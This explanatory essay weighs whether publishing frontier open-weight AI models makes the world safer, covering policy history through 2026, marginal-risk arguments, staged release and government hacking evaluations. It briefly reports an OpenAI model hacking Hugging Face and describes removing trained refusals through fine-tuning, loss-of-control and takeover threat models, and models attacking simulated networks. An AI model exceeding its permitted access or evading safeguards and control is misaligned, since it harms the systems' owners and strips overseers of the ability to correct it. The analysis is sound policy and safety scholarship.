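# Does openness of frontier AI models make the world safer or more dangerous?

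## What an open-weight release is, and who disagrees about it

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves. A large language model consists of billions of weights and a fairly short program for running them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model without asking its developer. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published the weights of large models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed.

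The dispute is about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, because publishing a model changes who can control what it does. Few people argue about publishing small or dated models.

### What a developer gives up

Developers train some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights. After the main training, they train the model on examples of requests it should refuse, until it refuses similar ones. They also filter requests and answers, monitor accounts, and ban customers who break the rules. These other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model runs without them.

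Trained refusals are part of the released file, but users can change them like everything else in it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. Each pass shifts the weights slightly towards the answers in the new examples. A hospital can use fine-tuning to teach a general model its own terminology, and somebody else can use it to teach the model to stop refusing. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also pointed to a cruder method, which is to delete any safety checks in the code that runs the model.

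If someone finds a prompt that gets a closed model to help with an attack, the developer can spot the requests in its logs, close the account, train a corrected version and switch every user to it at once. It can also withdraw the model. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). No such order could recall published weights. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working.

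Control is not completely lost for many ordinary users, because they rent an open-weight model from a hosting service and never handle the file. Airbnb, in a statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, said it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US providers. Such hosts can filter and monitor use much as a closed developer does, but someone intent on misuse has no reason to go through one.

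A developer can also widen access in steps. In 2019 OpenAI was unsure whether its text generator GPT-2 would be useful for phishing emails, and it tried what it called a staged release, publishing a family of models gradually. This gives the developer time to look for misuse before the next step, but each step is still irreversible.

People often call all such models "open source". Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls this an imprecise shorthand, since developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and anyone must be free to use, study, modify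 and share the result. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but the Initiative rejects the label because the licence prohibits some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Releasing the weights alone causes the loss of control described above, so the stricter definition matters little for the question of danger. It matters more for the claim that openness permits scrutiny, because a researcher who has only the weights cannot check the data and code used to train them.

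### How the camps formed in 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the files as a torrent on the message board 4chan. Meta had not planned a public release and could not undo it. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risk of misuse. In July Meta went further and released Llama 2 for commercial use.

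Zuckerberg explained the reasoning a year later in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that models should be safer from accidental harm when many outsiders can examine them. To limit deliberate harm, he favored wide deployment, which he said lets large, well-resourced actors check small malicious ones. He doubted that keeping American models closed would keep them from China, since a state that is good at espionage can steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. He also acknowledged Meta's own interest in openness, because the company does not rely on selling access to models for its income and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform.

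A second strand came from researchers outside the large companies. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter was about training, so signing it doesn't show what a person thinks of published weights. It prompted a reply from the open-source side within a week, when LAION, a German association best known for the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, launched *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to fund an international computing facility modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. The facility would have at least 100,000 high-performance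 accelerators, the specialised chips on which developers train large models, and democratically elected institutions would oversee it. Researchers there would work on GPT-4-class models and publish them openly, with the training data available for study.

The petition proposed that the facility contain safety laboratories with defined security levels, as in biological research, where recognised experts could carry out high-risk work and design countermeasures. Schuhmann and colleagues responded to the call for a slowdown by arguing that companies and states would carry on "in the dark", while the public research community, which was best able to scrutinise the technology, would stop. The proposal would restrict dangerous experiments to laboratories with graded security and also make results transparent and models open, but it has no rule for an experiment that produces a dangerous model.

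In *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), Open Future welcomed the plan as an alternative to the moratorium in which governments would build public capacity as well as regulate. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the petition page, shows 3,627 signatures and lists the petition as failed. It gives the status as not submitted by the petitioner, although the date 1 June 2023 appears beside the submission step.

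That October, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gathered a much broader group to sign its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement concedes that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. It replies that the same is true of proprietary technology, that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer, and that choosing regulation hastily can concentrate power. It calls the belief that tight proprietary control is the only protection from society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The signatories wanted investment in openness to speed up the understanding of risks through independent research, increase public accountability by helping regulators adopt monitoring tools, and lower the barriers for new entrants who want to build responsible AI.

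The page has 1,821 signatures. The signatories include the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, the founder of Wikipedia, and researchers such as Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini who are known for exposing harms in deployed AI systems. Two of LAION's petitioners also signed, as did three people from Mistral and two from Meta, companies with an obvious stake in the outcome. The group endorsed something narrower than the slogans around it. The signatories acknowledge "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", so their statement is good evidence of wide support for transparency but rather weak evidence of support for publishing the weights of any particular frontier model.

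### The case for holding weights back

Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, objects more to future releases than to past ones. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he accepts that publishing models may do more good than harm for now, because academics need models to study and the systems of the time did not seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He argues that elected governments, not the chief executives of AI companies, should decide when that is no longer true. As a counterexample to the view that sharing knowledge freely is always good, he gives the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

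Bengio also disputes the hope that many well-meaning owners of powerful AI would outmatch the few malicious ones. He argues that a well-meaning owner's system may still behave badly, and that an attacker may pick a field, such as biological weapons, where the defender starts far behind. He grants that closed models can be abused too, but weaknesses are easier to find in an open model, and its developer cannot repair the copies already in circulation. He takes the risk of concentrated power seriously, but instead of open release he proposes including outside stakeholders in the governance of the companies that build these systems and giving trusted researchers supervised access to the code. In the 2025 talk, he said that his own group works with open-weight models and that such models do help share power. Those concessions apply to the models of 2024 and 2025, and nothing in his argument supports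 extending them to later models without a new assessment.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit, takes part in this debate chiefly through its director, Dan Hendrycks. He and Bengio co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025). *Open Technical Problems* states that open-weight models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly", but also that they allow more open research and testing. It calls for technical work on sixteen problems, from training data to monitoring after deployment, and for more openness about methods and evaluations, but not for a ban on open-weight models.

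The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group with no connection to CAIS, made a plainer demand in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), recommending that government prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Fearing an AI catastrophe does not necessarily lead to supporting such restrictions. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights can, other things equal, reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from humanity, because they speed up safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

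### After DeepSeek-R1

Until the end of 2024, the debate over open-weight models was largely about Meta. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Since R1's release, the leading open-weight models have been mostly Chinese. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* says that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen dominate the field, and that Mistral is present but not at the frontier. According to Mozilla figures that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight.

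American developers, meanwhile, moved in different directions. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open language model in about five years. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that the company approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the leading closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. Meta delayed its largest Llama model, and Zuckerberg wrote that summer that the company would have to be careful about what it published.

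The shift from American to Chinese developers limits what American restrictions can do. A rule for American developers does not stop a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou from publishing model weights online. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, therefore doubts that American limits could keep capable models from malicious users. The US government can still regulate the use of Chinese models by American firms and agencies, and the supply of chips and training material to the companies that make them.

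Federal policy moved in the same direction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for a report on widely available weights, and the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, invited comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* records 332 of them, including a letter from Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology with nearly 50 signatories. According to Mozilla (2024), the signatories asked officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do, and to favour regulating applications over regulating models. In July 2024, the agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but that government should build the capacity to monitor and keep the option of acting later. NTIA also proposed auditing closed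 models as an early warning, because they tend to reach a capability first and so indicate what open-weight models will be able to do next.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open models. It treated American ones as a geopolitical asset that could become a standard abroad, and it left developers to decide whether to publish weights. In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which independent rankings placed among the top three models in the world, and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported on 20 July that officials were again considering a ban on Chinese models, on cybersecurity grounds. Officials were also considering milder measures, such as procurement limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese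 AI* (2026), and the Commerce Department had considered the year before whether to put several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of theft through large-scale distillation of American models, that is, training its own model on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were an option. Uren (2026) reports both statements in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* and thought the Entity List designations almost certain. He added that Beijing was apparently considering its own export limits, as models only four to seven months behind the best closed models became dangerous enough to worry a government that values control.

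Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the designations had not been made by October. Congress was instead considering proposals. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do much the same for the Defense Department and would cover models derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning or distillation. The Jerusalem Post reported that in November the administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and that officials had still not restricted anyone.

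Between 2024 and 2026, officials shifted from judging models by what they can do to judging them by where they come from. A procurement ban may protect federal systems from dependence on a foreign supplier, but it doesn't stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights from using them, and it wouldn't apply to a dangerous American open-weight model.

### The open letter of July 2026

Two days before the industry responded to talk of a ban, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's position was already mixed, as its spokesperson called for a national framework to evaluate new models but also said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness".

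On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories. They included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Constantin (2026) focused on those absences in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. The next day, TechRadar reported that OpenAI had signed, in *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave the total as 235 on 2 August. The August list on Microsoft's copy of the letter includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic never signed.

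Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper access for small firms and universities, more competition, and customers who are not locked in to one supplier. Its passage on safety concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. It cites no studies and relies mainly on an analogy with open-source software, where public inspection of code has found many bugs. The analogy is weakest when it comes to fixing problems, because releasing a corrected model does not make copies that people have already altered safe.

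Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian state would build more powerful models than the United States, a danger he thought did not depend on whether the weights were public. His second fear was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he thought open weights were potentially riskier. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are not the threat. He asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with much of the letter's economics but disputed its claims that open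 weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence took years to develop.

How much this differs from a ban depends on what happens to a model that fails the test. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls the statement ambiguous and points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a failed test blocks publication, mandatory testing could prevent the open release of frontier models without a ban on open-weight models as a category. Amodei answers that testing should settle the question, and that research may yet make open-weight models safer.

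Everyone in this exchange had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and it had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer that was among the first 25 signatories. Replit, another early signatory, builds its products on other companies' models and gains when those get cheaper. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to offer shares to the public. Critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks suspect that safety rules would mainly shut out these two companies' competitors. Amodei denied any such aim, though limits on distillation would protect Anthropic's products whatever their effect on national security. Axios suggests that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position. This holds for Nvidia and Replit, but less well for Google and OpenAI, which signed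 even though they sell mostly closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear free competitors less than it fears officials who decide which models a firm can offer, because it had to work closely with the government before it could launch GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

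## Arguments from marginal risk, irreversibility and concentrated power

Amodei's proposal to test every capable model doesn't settle what should count as a dangerous result. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if any library has the same explanation. For this reason, Mozilla and others asked American officials in 2024 to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what is already available.

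### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) states the idea most fully. Just over half of its 25 authors worked at universities, and several others worked at organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. She then describes how much of that harm already happens without open models and how society already defends against it. Next, she looks for evidence that open models add to the harm and considers how easily new or improved defences could counter any added harm. Finally, she states her uncertainties and assumptions so that others can dispute them.

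Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from tailored email fraud to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk, and three did not consider existing defences. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show on its own that open models increased it.

Their own two trial analyses reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from software that searches for security flaws to be low in early 2024, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone or laptop. The judgment on security flaws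 assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not shift the balance much. That assumption now looks weaker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early polling of experts which suggests that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose first that the baseline is web search, and that someone with some training in biology wants to make a biological weapon. The existing risk is what this person could do with a search engine and the published literature. The existing defences are the difficulty of laboratory work and DNA suppliers' screening of orders, which governments could tighten if models made attacks easier. Trials have compared people who have only the internet with people who also have a model. Two early trials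 cited by Kapoor and colleagues found no significant advantage from the models of the time, and NTIA's *Public Safety* concluded in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. On that evidence, the marginal risk was close to zero, assuming that later models would be no better.

If the baseline is instead a closed model of equal ability with safeguards, the threat is the same, but the existing risk includes any help the person can get from the closed model, and the existing defences include its refusals, monitoring and account bans. A trial would have to compare people using that model with people using an open one with its refusals removed. The closed model's developer can tighten its safeguards later. The main assumption is that those safeguards work.

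Suppose the person has a 10% chance of completing some stage of the work with web search, and a 20% chance with a capable open model. AI then adds ten percentage points over web search. How much of that comes from publishing the open model depends on how much the closed model already helps. If the closed model's safeguards are weak enough that it already raises the chance to 18%, publication adds only two points. If the safeguards hold and the closed model gives no help, publication adds the full ten. An analyst who only notes that the open model answers questions the closed one refuses will report a danger even when the same answers are available through web search.

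Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But weaker safeguards on closed models make the marginal risk of an open model look smaller, even though the total danger is greater.

### When small additions accumulate

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts produced with Bengio as chair, accepts marginal risk as the right measure, provided that companies or regulators first set a level of total risk that they will tolerate. Otherwise they may approve a long series of small increases that add up to a danger they would have refused at the start.

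For illustration, if each of ten successive releases raised the risk by only 10% over the level before it, the total risk would be about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10).

The report also gives the counterpoint that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the arithmetic above, defences that cut the risk by about 9% between releases would cancel every increase. Whether the risk accumulates therefore depends on how quickly defenders act, which no framework can establish in advance.

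*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this race in its advice to developers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, wrote it together. They set the threshold at the point where the exposure from a release exceeds what society can absorb, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later. They also recommend a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot add controls after release. However, their red lines describe unacceptable outcomes, so someone still has to judge when a model is too close to causing one.

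Marginal reasoning has a related weakness when several developers have equivalent models. The first to publish adds most of the risk, and each of the others can correctly say that it adds almost nothing. A developer that expects a competitor to publish next month can use the same excuse to publish first.

### The option to correct a mistake

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but open release has no "undo" function, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues put it in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They also explain that corrected versions help less than they do with ordinary software, because a software patch usually improves the program for its user, whereas a safety patch to a model often removes a capability. People who want that capability have a reason to keep the old copy.

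Delaying a model's open release preserves the option to decide later but forgoes some benefits. Suppose a year's delay forgoes benefits worth B, the model has a dangerous flaw with probability p, the flaw would do harm H, and a year of restricted use would reveal it with probability q. The delay is worthwhile when p × q × H is greater than B. With invented figures of 5% for p, 50% for q, 100 for H and 1 for B, the delay prevents an expected harm of 2.5 and forgoes benefits of 1.

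The argument from irreversibility therefore depends on the chance of learning something during the delay. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If so, a year without incidents would be only weak evidence of safety. The benefit of waiting also shrinks if another company publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

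The permanence of an open release also has some value. Closed developers regularly retire their models, which leaves researchers unable to repeat earlier experiments, and Kapoor and colleagues count lasting access among the scientific benefits of open weights. They also acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model, or the drawbacks of withholding it, against the risks of release.

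Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks that governments can put off restrictions on open weights until the first small disaster. In his view, politicians resist preparing for a threat and overreact once it arrives, so a campaign for early restrictions would use up goodwill and fail. He expects AI to make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more so, and he notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. He admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small one might not come first. His argument also overlooks that a ban passed after the first attack would leave the attacker's model, and every model as capable, on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

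### Staged release and structured access

Seger and colleagues, led by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, looked for options between publishing a model and keeping it private. They accept that openness has brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far. They argue that some highly capable models of the near future will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but might become safe to publish as defences improve. They expect openness to favour attackers more in AI than in ordinary software, because researching a model's weaknesses takes time and the fixes are rarely complete, but they call this conclusion tentative. Kapoor and colleagues counted Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks among the six incomplete studies, since it did not describe the existing risk or give evidence that open models add to it.

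That criticism weakens their forecast more than their proposals, which are mostly ways to find out how dangerous a model is before the decision to release it becomes final. In their version of staged release, a developer offers successively larger versions through an interface it controls and watches how people use each one. The developer does not publish any weights during these stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If it has to keep adding safeguards between stages, that is a warning against publishing the weights, because anyone could remove those safeguards from a published copy.

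Structured access means giving particular people the access they need for particular work. Vetted researchers might download the weights under agreed conditions, or use a special interface to fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Outside auditors could test it before release. However, downloaded weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did, and developers may choose friendly auditors. Staged release delays the benefits and can lose developers customers to competitors unless regulation covers the whole industry. Inviting the public to report faults does not fully replace access to the weights. OpenAI's trial of rewards for safety reports on ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, but few identified problems that its own testers had missed.

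Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through an interface, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI made the release decision itself, as other developers do. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that no shared standards guide developers.

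The European Union's AI Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from some of the documentation duties that apply to other general-purpose models, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act identifies such models by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Above that threshold, developers must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights, though the Act doesn't forbid publication. Developers can measure computation easily and early, but the *International AI Safety Report* calls it an unreliable proxy for risk. It also doesn't measure marginal risk, since a model can exceed the threshold without adding anything to what people already have.

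### Who gains from closure

Restricting publication could leave a few companies in charge of a technology that everyone depends on. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and argues that universities can barely use systems built on their own research. If such models stay closed, the few companies able to make them also decide who may use them and what the models may output. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with the power of social media platforms. They add that if people relied heavily on a single model, its flaws would spread everywhere, just as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws exposed computers worldwide because so many used the same makers' processors.

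Some advocates of openness also say that established companies encourage fear of open models to burden their competitors, a form of regulatory capture. Much of that dispute concerned California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Andrew Dickson calls the bill's provisions on open models relatively modest. He quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who called the bill an attack on open source, and notes that the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, raised similar concerns. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

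The companies' positions don't fit the regulatory capture argument well. OpenAI and Google, which had the most to gain from restricting open competitors, opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. The cost threshold also exempted small developers from the bill's requirements, although they would have suffered indirectly if Meta had stopped publishing models for them to build on.

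Rules can protect established firms whether or not they are meant to. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes Amodei admitting that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems. But thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complains that open-source advocates oppose even a bill that in practice restricts only the closed laboratories, and argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, sees self-interest on every side. If so, each rule should be judged by how much danger it removes and whom it burdens, rather than by the motives of its supporters or opponents.

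Several scholars also doubt that publishing weights disperses much power. Some critics accuse companies of "openwashing" when they take credit for openness but restrict a model's licence or training data. There is also an economic objection, which applies even to models with generous licences. Kapoor and colleagues, citing work by David Widder and others, accept that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among chip makers and computing providers. Basdevant and colleagues note that adapting a large model can itself require heavy spending on hardware, so well-resourced laboratories keep their influence. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a company that publishes a popular model may even gain power, because outsiders improve its technology for free and become a pool of trained recruits. The report states that open weights will probably increase competition among firms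 that build applications, but that their effect on competition among model developers is uncertain.

The high cost of training also limits one danger of openness. Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he imagined that anyone with a powerful system could become a frontier laboratory. He worries less now because most people can use an open model but cannot improve on it. That also means they still depend on someone else to make the next one.

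### Loss of control

Most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights, according to Alexander. He estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the closed frontier. If developers of closed models had learned to make them safe, that lead would give them time to warn the world and prepare. In August 2024, researchers gave Dickson a similar view, that dangerous behaviour would appear first inside a leading laboratory and society could then stop further open releases. The programmer antirez also expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, and cites the episode in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face.

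Dickson doubts almost every step in this chain. A laboratory might not disclose what it found, and researchers haven't agreed on what would count as a serious warning. A single developer that kept publishing would defeat everyone else's restraint. Governments would have to act worldwide within the capability lag, which the research institute Epoch AI then estimated at about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months. Dickson doesn't ask for a ban, because he thinks enforcing one would take severe penalties and intensive surveillance. His objection shows that a six-month lead helps only if somebody has a plan for using it.

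Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They report the evidence fairly, but a developer could not withdraw an open model that escaped control.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (June 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that releasing open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-safeguarded closed models had that ability. He still thought the release was probably worthwhile for someone mainly worried about AI takeover, because it would help safety research and raise public awareness. But he called the deaths "a large tax in blood" and declined to campaign for the release.

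Greenblatt's result follows from his high estimates of AI risk. He put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. Open weights would therefore offset 100,000 deaths if they lowered that total by one part in 16,000. They could also raise it by the same amount, for instance by helping outsiders build more capable systems, an effect he acknowledges. His conclusion depends on whether open weights slightly lower or slightly raise the total, which nobody has measured. The gain for safety research may also be modest, since much of that work uses small models and would not need frontier weights. Greenblatt says the benefit would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

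He expects open release to be harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and adapt without human help. A developer relying on his argument must first show that its model can do neither.

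## Tests of what open-weight models can do and whether their safeguards hold

Governments and companies have published detailed tests of how well open-weight models can hack, partly because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked. Evidence on biological weapons is harder to get because nobody can safely run a complete experiment.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

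In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, published its first estimate of the capability lag in hacking, which is the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

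AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks in fields such as cryptography and web security. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight normally require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

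AISI then had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

AISI's overall estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two parts. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the new figure applies only to the best open-weight model, since V4-Pro trailed by more than 7 months on the network. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill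 or because it lost track of a long plan.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

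The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They have no staff or software defending them, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with some access to the network. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost roughly $85 with either of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Someone could make dozens of attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for a lower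 success rate.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately also put the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. CAISI and UK AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven.

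The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to write an exploit, code that turns a flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

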